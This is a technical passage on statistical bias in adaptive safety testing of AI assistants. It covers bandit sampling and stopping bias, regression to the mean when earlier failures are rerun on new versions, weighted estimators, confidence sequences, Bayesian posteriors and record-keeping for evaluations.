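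Their reply includes a formula that covers both adaptive sampling and adaptive stopping for a stratum chosen in advance:

bias = − Cov(observed rate, number of runs) / (expected number of runs)

The covariance is positive if high observed rates tend to go with many runs. In the example with one or two runs and a true rate of 20%, the covariance is 0.096 and the expected number of runs is 1.2, so the bias is −0.096/1.2 = −0.08. When the evaluator stops at the first failure, high observed rates go with few runs, so the covariance is negative and the bias is upward.

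For a stratum chosen after the test, Shin and colleagues look at a quantity that equals one divided by the stratum's number of runs if the evaluator reports that stratum, and zero otherwise. The reported failure rate is too high on average if changing one of the stratum's results from a pass to a failure never lowers this quantity, and too low on average if the change never raises it.

Shin and colleagues analysed lil'UCB, which samples arms with high averages more often, stops when one arm has far more samples than the others, and reports that arm. The sampling rule pushes the arm's observed average down, while the stopping rule and the final choice push it up. They proved that the reported arm's average is always biased upward. In their simulations, this bias was larger when the arms were further apart, because the algorithm stopped sooner, with fewer samples. It was still an open question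 whether the same is true of other algorithms for finding the best arm.

Two teams using similar algorithms could get errors in opposite directions. If a team plans in advance to report the rate for teenagers and uses a bandit to allocate a fixed 2,000 runs, it will tend to understate that rate. A team that uses lil'UCB's stopping rule and reports whichever group the algorithm selects will tend to overstate that group's rate.

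The bias also depends on how a test ends. *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) examines the bias among only those tests that end in a particular way. Suppose the evaluator tests C until the first failure but gives up after 20 runs. About 64% of tests find a failure, and their reported failure rates average 23%. The other 36% report 0%, which is below the true rate of 5%. The average over all tests is 14.7%, so someone who knew only that this stopping rule exaggerates risk might wrongly think that a report of 0% was, if anything, too high.

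Shin and colleagues proved that this pattern holds generally for tests with an upper stopping boundary. On average, the observed rate is too high when the test crosses the boundary and too low when it reaches the maximum number of runs without crossing. With boundaries on both sides, results are exaggerated in what they call "the direction of decision". They found a similar pattern for sequential halving, which drops the worse half of the arms in each round. On average, the selected arm looks too good and a rejected arm looks too bad, even though each arm's average over all tests is too low.

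The table applies this to the pair of bets described in the section on stopping, made against a 3% limit. The figures are approximate and do not account for the occasional wrong verdict.

| Stratum | True rate | Verdict | Average observed rate at the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | Below the limit | 0.15% |
| B | 1% | Below the limit | 0.7% |
| C | 5% | Above the limit | 6% |
| D | 15% | Above the limit | 17% |

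The verdicts are still reliable because the bets allow for stopping at any time, but the estimated failure rates are inaccurate. Weighting these rates by population share would give an average estimate of about 1.07% for P, close to the true 1.04%. The errors happen to cancel here, but they might not with different shares or failure rates.

### How large the sampling bias is

The bias disappears in long tests if the reported stratum keeps receiving runs. In their companion paper, Shin and colleagues proved that the stratum's observed failure rate then converges to its true rate, even when sampling, stopping and the choice of stratum are adaptive. Growth in the average number of runs does not guarantee this convergence. Under the rule that abandons a stratum after one pass, the average can grow with the budget even though 80% of evaluators make only one run.

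For a finite test, Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculated the bias under UCB1 and related algorithms with a fixed total number of runs. If m strata are tied for the highest failure rate, the bias of each one's observed rate is approximately

−2 × (1 − 1/m) × s_h² / (f × √n_h)

where s_h is the standard deviation of a run and f measures how much the algorithm explores. For UCB1, f is √(2 ln B). For a stratum that is not among the worst, the same formula applies without the term in brackets.

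Wang and colleagues compare this bias with the ordinary standard error, s_h / √n_h. When strata are tied for worst, the bias shrinks faster than the standard error by only a logarithmic factor, because small chance differences decide which of them gets more runs. For a stratum that is clearly not the worst, the bias shrinks in proportion to the square of the standard error. For a single worst stratum, it shrinks faster still, because the algorithm eventually tests that stratum most of the time whatever its early results.

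The bias can be much smaller than the standard error even though it shrinks almost as slowly. Suppose two strata are tied at a 15% failure rate and UCB1 gives each of them 600 of the 2,000 runs. The formula puts the bias at about 0.13 points, while the standard error is about 1.5 points. The ratio of bias to standard error is small partly because it grows with s_h, which is only 0.36 for a 15% failure rate and lower for rarer failures. The formula is for long tests, so its estimate for 2,000 runs is only approximate.

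The bias can also affect a test of whether a group's rate is below a limit. For three tied arms, 1,000 samples and a standard deviation of 0.99, Wang and colleagues calculated that a test with an intended error risk of 5% would wrongly put the mean below the stated value 6.8% of the time. In safety testing, this error would clear a group that should not pass. With the smaller standard deviation in the example of two tied strata, the same formula gives about 5.5%. The formula assumes normally distributed outcomes, which is a poor description of pass/fail runs.

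Exploring more reduces the bias but finds fewer failures. Within this family of algorithms, the bias relative to the standard error is inversely proportional to f, while the number of missed failures grows with the square of f, so halving the relative bias means missing about four times as many failures. The analysis does not cover Thompson sampling. UCB1 also explores for an unusually long time when failures are rare, so its small bias in these examples may not indicate how biased more efficient bandits are. For instance, the rule with 20 pilot runs understated D's rate by 1.8 points.

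### Rerunning old failures on a new version

A bandit gives the evaluator a set of profiles on which the assistant failed. After updating the assistant, developers can run the new version on the same profiles and count how many failures are gone. This count is useful for checking specific repairs, but it exaggerates the overall improvement.

Suppose the evaluator has tested the old version once on each of 1,000 profiles from D and kept the 150 that failed. Some of those profiles reliably cause failures, while others failed partly by bad luck. If the evaluator ran the unchanged old version on the 150 profiles again, each would fail with probability

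p + ICC × (1 − p)

where ICC is again the share of the variance that lies between profiles. With an ICC of 0.6, the probability is 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 66%. About 51 of the 150 failures would disappear without any change to the assistant. This is regression to the mean. Extreme results are partly due to chance, so a repeat tends to be less extreme.

Suppose the new version also fails on 15% of D's profiles, but not always on the same ones. The table uses an assumed correlation of 0.5 between a profile's risk under the old version and its risk under the new one.

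| | Failures among the 150 profiles that failed | Failures among the 850 that passed | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, first test | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Old version, run again | 99 | 51 | 150 |
| New version | 61 | 89 | 150 |

The update appeared to remove 59% of failures because 89 of the 150 saved profiles no longer failed. But 89 of the profiles that the evaluator had discarded now failed, so the total number of failures in the stratum did not change.

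A real improvement would look larger than it is. If the new version halved the risk for every profile, about 50 of the 150 would still fail, so the risk would appear to fall by two thirds instead of half. Keeping only profiles that failed twice reduces this bias but does not remove it. If the risks follow a Beta distribution with the same average and ICC, about 79% of those profiles would fail a third time under the old version.

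Some evidence of such changes comes from software testing. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build a web application in stages, repeated earlier tests at later stages. Among tests that had failed before, 29.0% scored better the second time and 21.0% passed fully. *EvoWeb* attributes the improvements to the agents' repairs, but notes that some score changes come from variation in the automated judge. Repeating tests on an unchanged application would show how many of the changes come from the judge.

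*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. It found that such flips were common when developers updated language models for standard classification tasks. A test set made up only of the old model's failures always has a negative flip rate of zero, because it contains no cases that the old model got right.

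Predicting which of the old passes need another test is also hard. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested ways to predict negative flips, where the new model fails a request the old one passed, and send the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. The new model's confidence caught 40.0% of the flips on mathematics questions after an update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, but none on programming tasks after an update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2. A signal based on both versions caught 29.4% of the flips on those programming tasks.

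Test sets built from one model's failures can also be unfair to that model in a comparison. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found signs that examples people wrote to defeat a particular model disproportionately hurt that model's performance. If the examples were written to defeat the old version of an assistant, the new version has an advantage even if it is no better.

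OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, and found its individual claims 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. OpenAI says it takes its comparison figures from the latest versions of the older models, so it probably generated new answers from both. That would remove the part of the gain due to bad luck in the original answers. But the set could still contain too many questions on which the older models are systematically weak, and too few on which GPT-5.5 makes new errors. Selecting old failures doesn't guarantee an apparent improvement, though, because GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-5.4 on OpenAI's benchmark of difficult conversations, which was also built from earlier models' weaknesses.

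In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from production and human red-teaming. How much of this gain would carry over to ordinary users depends on how the requests were chosen, and above all on whether they were chosen partly because GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on them.

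## Designing adaptive tests that still give valid failure rates

An evaluator who wants to find failures with a bandit and still report a valid failure rate can estimate the rate from separate runs, weight each result using its sampling probability, or use intervals that allow for adaptive choices. Each method reduces precision, finds fewer failures or requires more record-keeping. Some Bayesian statisticians argue that the results need no correction.

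### Separate runs for finding and for estimating

The simplest remedy is to split the budget between a bandit and Neyman allocation. In the running example, the bandit could divide 1,000 runs among strata A to D in the same proportions as before (50, 50, 100 and 800), which would reveal about 126 failures. Neyman allocation would divide the other 1,000 runs into 413, 263, 230 and 94, which would reveal about 29 more. The evaluator can use all 155 failures to improve the assistant, but estimates P from the second set of runs alone, with a standard error of 0.24 points.

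Using all 2,000 runs to find failures would give 251 failures, and using them all to estimate the failure rate would give a standard error of 0.17 points. Splitting the runs between the two aims gives about 40% fewer failures and a standard error 1.4 times as large. But the estimate needs no correction, whichever algorithm chose the first 1,000 runs.

The number of runs for each group in the estimation half has to be fixed before that half begins. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper about human audits of AI output, states that the stratified estimate is unbiased if the allocation is fixed and the auditor samples at random within each stratum. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, allows an allocation based on estimated variances only if those estimates come from pilot data, not the final results.

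The bandit half can serve as that pilot if it runs first. If it finds 0, 0, 5 and 120 failures in the four strata, then after smoothing, Neyman's formula gives those strata 643, 183, 126 and 48 runs in the second half. The standard error is 0.27 points, slightly larger than if the allocation had used the true rates.

Splitting also removes the winner's curse. If D looks like the worst group in the first half, the second half gives an unbiased estimate of D's failure rate. But with 94 runs, that estimate has a standard error of 3.7 points. An evaluator who plans to publish it should reserve more runs for the worst group, and 400 would reduce the standard error to 1.8 points.

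An unbiased estimate also needs a confidence interval. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives one that holds for any failure rates, but with these 1,000 runs it would be ±5.0 points because it assumes the largest possible variance. The usual normal approximation gives about ±0.5 points. It is less reliable here because the 413 runs in A have a 44% chance of containing no failures, in which case the calculated standard error would be about 0.18 points instead of 0.24.

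### Weighting by the sampling probabilities

Splitting the budget leaves half the results out of the estimate. Inverse-probability weighting can use all the results, even when the sampling probabilities depend on earlier ones.

Before run t, the evaluator calculates a sampling probability e_t(h) for every stratum from the results so far, and draws a stratum at random with those probabilities. If the draw selects stratum h and the run has outcome y (1 for a failure), the run contributes

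w_h × y / e_t(h)

The estimate of P is the sum of these contributions divided by B. To see why it is unbiased, take any history of results before run t. The average contribution of the next run is

Σ e_t(h) × w_h × p_h / e_t(h) = Σ w_h × p_h = P

The probabilities cancel regardless of the history, so every run contributes P on average. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) point out in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* that the proof depends on dividing by a fixed number. The observed rate in a stratum is biased because its denominator, the number of runs there, depends on the results.

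Suppose a test has two runs, and the first goes to a stratum with a true failure rate of 20%. The second run goes to the same stratum with probability 90% if the first run fails and 10% if it passes, and otherwise goes to another stratum. Over many repetitions of this test, the stratum's observed failure rate averages 13.6%. The weighted estimate averages exactly 20%. It counts a failure on the second run as 1/0.9 failures if the first run failed and 1/0.1 if it passed, then divides the total by two even if the stratum got only one run.

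But individual estimates can be impossible. In 1.6% of these tests, a pass is followed by a failure that had only a 10% chance of being observed, so the weighted estimate is (0 + 10) / 2, or 500%.

The method doesn't work with UCB1 and similar algorithms, because weighting requires every stratum to have a nonzero probability of being chosen for each run, and UCB1 chooses one stratum with certainty. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) excludes such algorithms for this reason. It allows Thompson sampling, which gives every option some chance, but notes that the probabilities may be hard to compute.

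The evaluator can simulate 10,000 Thompson draws, count how often each stratum comes out highest, and turn the counts into selection probabilities, with a minimum for every stratum. The evaluator then picks the next stratum at random using these probabilities. They may only approximate Thompson sampling, but the weighting requires only that the evaluator know the exact probabilities used.

### Exploration floors

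Weighting removes the bias but doesn't restore the precision lost by using the bandit. Suppose the sampling probabilities are 5%, 5%, 10% and 80% throughout the test. A failure in A adds 0.70 / 0.05 = 14 to the weighted total, which is divided by 2,000 runs, so it raises the estimate of P by 0.7 percentage points. A failure in D raises it by about 0.001 percentage points. The 240 failures expected in D together raise the estimate by less than a single failure in A.

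An exploration floor limits these jumps by giving every stratum a minimum sampling probability throughout the test. The table compares two floors with the bandit without a floor and the split budget, assuming constant sampling probabilities.

| Design | Sampling probabilities, A to D | Expected failures | Effect of one failure in A on P | Standard error of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit without a higher floor | 5%, 5%, 10%, 80% | 251 | 0.70 points | 0.39 points |
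| Floor of half the population share, all other runs in D | 35%, 10%, 4%, 51% | 160 | 0.10 points | 0.27 points |
| Coin toss between Neyman allocation and the bandit | 23.1%, 15.6%, 16.5%, 44.7% | 155 | 0.15 points | 0.21 points |
| Split budget, P estimated from the Neyman half | – | 155 | 0.17 points | 0.24 points |

In the third design, the evaluator tosses a coin before each run. If it lands heads, the evaluator draws the stratum at random, using the Neyman shares as probabilities. Otherwise, the evaluator follows the bandit. The mix of runs is the same as with a split budget, but all 2,000 results enter the estimate, so the standard error falls from 0.24 to 0.21 points. That gain may not justify the work of recording every probability, since a split budget is easier to explain and harder to get wrong.

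A floor tied to population share protects the estimate from A but not from C, which gets only 4% of the runs in the second design and accounts for more than half of the remaining variance. The floor should also depend on how variable each stratum is. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses both size and variability in an audit of labels, with 300 strata defined by label and camera station. Stratum size alone determines 40% of the sampling probability. The rest also depends on how much errors in the stratum are likely to affect the final result and how variable that effect is. As a result, no stratum's sampling probability can fall below 40% of its proportional share, and no weight can exceed 2.5.

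### When the probabilities drift

The standard errors in the table assume constant sampling probabilities. In a real adaptive test, these probabilities depend on earlier random results, which makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable even when the estimate is unbiased.

Hadad and colleagues show the problem with two identical arms. Each arm gets half the samples in the first half of the experiment, then the arm with the higher average so far gets 90% of the samples in the second half. In a million simulations of a million samples each, the plain average of an arm was too low. The weighted average was unbiased but did not follow a normal distribution. An arm that started well got many more samples, so its estimate was precise, while an arm that started badly got few samples with large weights, so its estimate varied widely. An interval based on one normal curve doesn't describe the mixture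 of these two cases.

Their remedy adds a second set of weights, h_t, which depend only on past results. In the simplest version, h_t is proportional to the square root of the sampling probability. If A's probability drops from 25% to 5%, a failure there counts five times as much as before under ordinary weighting, but only about 2.2 times as much with the extra weights. The evaluator estimates each stratum's rate this way and then combines the rates using the population shares.

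The estimate is no longer exactly unbiased, because the evaluator divides by the sum of the h_t, which depends on the results. As the test gets longer, this bias shrinks toward zero and the estimate divided by its standard error approaches a normal distribution. Hadad and colleagues also subtract a running prediction of the arm's average from each result before weighting the result, then add the prediction back. This reduces the variance without adding bias, but it would help little in A, where the prediction is close to zero.

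In simulations with three arms and up to 100,000 samples, intervals from the adaptive weights had roughly the intended coverage, even for an arm with only about 50 samples. Ordinary intervals around the plain average had coverage far from the intended level when the arms were equal or nearly equal. However, the plain average often had a smaller error than the adaptively weighted estimate, especially when the arms differed a lot. An evaluator who only needs a rough figure may reasonably prefer the plain average despite its bias.

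The method has two limitations for safety testing. The simulated outcomes were symmetric around their average, whereas outcomes in a stratum with one failure in 500 runs are extremely skewed. The simulations also set the minimum sampling probability far too low for rare failures. Hadad and colleagues require only that sampling probabilities don't shrink too fast, and their simulations used a floor of t^(−0.7) / K for K arms. With four strata and 2,000 runs, that guarantees each stratum about seven runs. The theorem applies to very long tests, so in a short one the evaluator has to choose a much higher floor.

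*Mitigating Bias in Adaptive Data Gathering via Differential Privacy* (Neel and Roth, 2018) adds noise to the running averages during testing, so that no single result can change the allocation much, instead of correcting the results afterwards. If the noise satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε, the bias of a stratum's observed rate is at most (e^ε − 1) × p_h. For ε = 0.1, the bias of D's rate would be at most 1.6 points. But the noise formula, ignoring constant factors, allows an error of well over 100 failures after 500 runs, when D would have only 75, so the method suits much larger budgets.

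### Weighting the judge's verdicts

Adaptive choices can also bias a test when a language model scores the runs and people check some of its verdicts, because the evaluator will usually pick the doubtful ones. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* that averaging only the checked cases can give a biased answer, however many cases are checked. Their estimate starts from the model's average score and adds a correction that weights each human check by the inverse of the probability that the case was selected for checking.

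Suppose the judge marks 100 of 1,000 runs in a stratum as failures. People check all 100, along with a random tenth of the 900 passes. They overturn 20 of the failures and find 3 failures among the 90 passes they check. The corrected count is 100 − 20 + 3 × 10 = 110, or 11%. Dividing the 83 confirmed failures by the 190 checked runs would give 44%.

Checking a judge's verdicts with higher probability where the judge is less reliable saves money. In simulations by Ao and colleagues, this cut the total cost of choosing the best of several systems by about half compared with checking at a uniform rate. Their confidence intervals stay valid even when the checks depend on earlier results and the test stops early.

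### Confidence sequences for the population rate

The weighted estimate divides by a fixed B, so its simple proof fails if the evaluator stops when the results look good. Confidence sequences solve this because they hold for every number of runs at once. The evaluator can build one from the weighted results or a separate one for each stratum.

For the single sequence, the evaluator treats the weighted contributions as one stream of numbers, each with expected value P. Waudby-Smith and colleagues derived confidence sequences for such streams that allow the sampling probabilities to change in response to earlier results. The width of these confidence sequences depends on how much the contributions actually vary, not on the largest possible weight. In their example, most patients have a 1 in 5 chance of getting a new drug, but a small high-risk group has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Most weights are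 then 5, so an interval designed for weights of 1,000 would be needlessly wide.

With separate sequences, the evaluator keeps a valid interval for each stratum and sums the intervals, weighted by population share. This method doesn't need sampling probabilities, and it works with UCB1 provided the evaluator chooses each stratum before seeing the outcome of that run. It also shows which strata the failures are in and lets others recalculate P with different shares.

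Hait calculated how much these extra guarantees widen the interval. With J strata of equal size and variance, each stratum gets only 1/J of the runs, so its interval is √J times as wide as one based on all of them. Chance errors in different strata partly cancel in an ordinary stratified estimate, but adding up the intervals allows for every stratum being off in the same direction at once. The combined interval is therefore at least √J times as wide as the single sequence. It is somewhat wider still because each stratum's interval needs a higher confidence level for all J to hold at once.

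In the running example, Neyman allocation gives P a standard error of 0.17 points, while the share-weighted standard errors of the four strata add up to 0.33, about twice as large. Allowing for four intervals at once raises this ratio to about two and a half, so the evaluator would need about six times as many runs to make up the difference.

Adding up intervals also changes the best allocation. Neyman allocation minimizes the sum of (w_h s_h)² / n_h. The evaluator now wants to minimize the sum of w_h s_h / √n_h, and the solution is

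n_h proportional to (w_h s_h)^(2/3)

This gives more runs than Neyman allocation to strata with small values of w_h s_h. In the example, the strata get 717, 530, 485 and 268 runs instead of 826, 525, 460 and 189. The combined interval becomes less than 1% narrower, so the choice of rule hardly matters here. Hait also warns that the formula may not fit strata with almost no variance, such as A, whose intervals can shrink faster than 1/√n.

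Hait's tests compared pairs of AI systems instead of estimating a failure rate. In simulations with four strata, the best design with separate sequences needed a median of 4,520 paired evaluations to show which system was better, while a single sequence that sampled strata by population share needed 965. Hait then replayed stored answers to MMLU questions from 57 subjects. The single sequence needed a median of 305 paired evaluations, and the best separate design needed about 24,000 to 30,400, depending on how the subjects were weighted. The allocation rule mattered much less, changing the number of evaluations the separate design needed by 6% to 27%.

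These ratios come from one pair of models and one deliberately cautious way of combining intervals, but they still suggest that an evaluator should decide which guarantees the report needs before refining the allocation. Someone who has to approve each user group separately needs an interval for each group and can't avoid the extra testing that requires.

Hait shows that an evaluator who is unsure of the population shares can use one set of runs to support a sequence for each of several possible sets of shares, as long as the evaluator names those sets in advance. This is more efficient than using separate sequences. Suppose the shares are either 2% for D and 70% for A, or 4% for D and 68% for A. The evaluator can choose sampling probabilities that keep every weight at or below 1.02 under both sets of shares, so covering both loses very little efficiency.

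### Combining evidence across strata

Spertus, Sridhar and Stark (2024), in *Sequential Stratified Inference for the Mean*, developed a method between these two designs that gives an interval only for P but doesn't need sampling probabilities. They designed it for election audits, in which officials compare paper ballots with the machine count and may have to sample each county separately.

Suppose the evaluator wants to show that P is below 2%. Many combinations of stratum rates would make P exactly 2%. For example, A's rate could be 1.57% with the other three as in the example, or D's could be 63% with the other three as in the example. The evaluator has to rule out every combination that puts P at 2% or more. Passes in A are evidence against the first combination, and passes in D are evidence against the second.

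For each combination of failure rates, the evaluator runs a betting test, as described earlier, in every stratum and multiplies together the factors by which the stakes grew. A product of at least 20 rules out the combination at the 5% level. With four strata, each stake only has to grow to about 2.1 times its original size, because 2.1⁴ is roughly 20. If the evaluator instead built a separate bound for each stratum, each stake would have to grow to about 78 times its original size to rule out a rate.

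The choice of the next stratum may depend on all earlier results and can be deterministic, so the method works with UCB1. The evaluator still has to sample at random within each stratum. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since there are infinitely many combinations to rule out. Spertus and colleagues report that some ways of betting are practical for only two or three strata, while others work for any number. Hait did not compare this method numerically with the single weighted sequence, so it is unclear which needs fewer runs when failures are rare.

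Spertus and colleagues also show why the usual t-test is risky for data like these. In their example, 99% of values lie just above 0.5, the other 1% are zero, and the true average is exactly 0.5. With 50 draws from each of two strata, there is a 37% chance of drawing no zeros. The sample would then have an average above 0.5 and no variation, so an evaluator using a t-test with a stated error risk of 5% would wrongly conclude that the true average is above 0.5. A long run of passes in stratum A can mislead an evaluator in the same way.

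### The case for leaving a Bayesian posterior uncorrected

All these remedies try to control how often an estimate or interval goes wrong over many repetitions of the test. A Bayesian analysis asks instead what the evaluator should believe given the results of this test. The argument that it needs no correction goes as follows:

1. The probability of the whole record is a product. Some factors give the chance of each outcome, and depend on the failure rates. The others give the chance of each choice of stratum and of each decision to stop or continue.
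2. The evaluator makes those choices using past results only, so their factors are the same for every possible set of failure rates.
3. The posterior, the distribution of belief after the test, depends only on the prior and on how the probability of the record varies with the failure rates.
4. The factors for allocation and stopping therefore cancel, and the posterior is the same as if the evaluator had fixed the numbers of runs in advance.

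If every failure rate is equally plausible at the start, five failures in 100 runs give a Beta(6, 96) distribution for the failure rate, whether the evaluator planned to stop after 100 runs or at the fifth failure.

Kher and colleagues rely on this argument when they use earlier answers to choose the next prompt. They contrast their posterior with earlier confidence intervals for language models, which assume a sample size fixed in advance. Pilditch's stopping package, optstop, relies on the same argument.

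The argument is logically sound, but there is disagreement about how useful its conclusion is. One problem is that the prior can noticeably change the estimate when failures are rare. Suppose the bandit gives the strata 100, 100, 200 and 1,600 runs and finds 0, 1, 10 and 240 failures. The observed rates give an estimate of 0.90% for P. A uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible at the start, gives a posterior mean of 1.81%. The Jeffreys prior (Beta(0.5, 0.5)), another common default, gives 1.36%. Both priors are meant to be neutral, yet with the same data the first estimate is a third higher than the second.

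The choice of prior would matter much less under proportional allocation. With 3, 4, 8 and 6 failures in 1,400, 400, 160 and 40 runs, the two priors give overall failure rates of 1.23% and 1.14%. The allocation doesn't enter the formula for the posterior, but it affects how much the estimate depends on the prior. If a bandit runs few tests on group A, the estimate for 70% of the population comes largely from the prior.

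A second objection is that the posterior doesn't guarantee a long-run error rate for each possible failure rate. In the section on stopping, an evaluator who checked an ordinary 95% lower bound after every run had a 14% chance of wrongly flagging a group whose true rate was exactly 3%. For pass/fail results, that bound equals the Bayesian lower bound with a prior density proportional to 1/p. A Bayesian with this prior who flagged the group once the posterior probability of a rate above 3% passed 95% would therefore raise the same false alarms.

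Bayesians can reply that this covers only one failure rate, chosen because it is the hardest case. If the true rates of many groups followed a proper prior, at least 95% of the groups flagged at that level would exceed the limit, no matter when the evaluator stopped. That is correct, but it helps only those who accept the prior, and a regulator deciding about one assistant has little reason to assume that its failure rates came from the developer's prior. Hadad and colleagues, citing work by the statistician Philip Dawid, also note that purely Bayesian estimates from adaptive data can perform poorly over repeated use.

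The third objection concerns selection that the model leaves out. Under Premise 2, every choice must depend only on results included in the analysis. This premise fails if a tester steers runs towards a group after reading conversations that never enter the data. The model also fails if a tester chooses the riskiest profiles within D, because the analysis treats the runs in D as random draws with a single failure rate.

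Bayesian analysis can correct for the winner's curse that comes from selecting the worst-looking group, but only if the prior reflects the similarity between groups. In the earlier example of ten groups with a true rate of 5% and 100 runs each, the highest observed rate averaged 8.6%. With a separate uniform prior for each group, the posterior mean for that group would average about 9.4%, which is even further from the true rate. A model that treats the ten rates as draws from one common distribution would pull the estimate back towards 5%.

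It therefore seems sensible to use the posterior to guide the test and to base the published rate on a method that accounts for the adaptive design. An evaluator who publishes a posterior can show the result under at least two priors. They can also simulate the full procedure, including its allocation and stopping rules, under several plausible sets of failure rates and report how often the intervals contained the true rates.

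### What to record

Other people can apply these methods to a finished test only if the evaluator recorded more than the number of runs and failures in each stratum.

The report should give the population shares and their source, and explain how the evaluator defined the strata and drew profiles within each one. Readers can then recalculate P if usage changes or a survey turns out to be wrong.

For each run, evaluators should log the sampling probability of every stratum before they know the outcome. Simple weighting uses only the probability of the stratum sampled, but Hadad and colleagues' adaptive weights for a stratum also use its probability in runs that sampled other strata. These probabilities are difficult to reconstruct later because, under Thompson sampling, they depend on the prior, the software and any results still pending. If the algorithm was deterministic, evaluators should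 say so in the report so that nobody tries to apply weights.

Evaluators should report the **stopping rule**, including any maximum number of runs, and why the test ended. Readers need this to tell whether an ordinary confidence interval applies and whether the observed failure rate is likely to be too high or too low. If the evaluators abandoned the planned rule, they should report when and why.

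The log should also keep the **order of the runs**, with the outcome and stratum of each. Betting tests that adjust their stakes during the test need this order, as do the LURE weights from active testing. The order also helps show whether the failure rate changed during the test, such as after an update to the assistant or the judge. Pilditch's method requires items in random order, but Inspect, the evaluation software that optstop works with, does not shuffle them by default. A report should state whether the evaluator turned shuffling on.

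Finally, the record has to include runs that the evaluator discarded, such as conversations that crashed or had unclear verdicts. If long conversations crash more often and fail more often, leaving out the crashed ones lowers the observed failure rate, and the weights above cannot correct for runs missing from the log.
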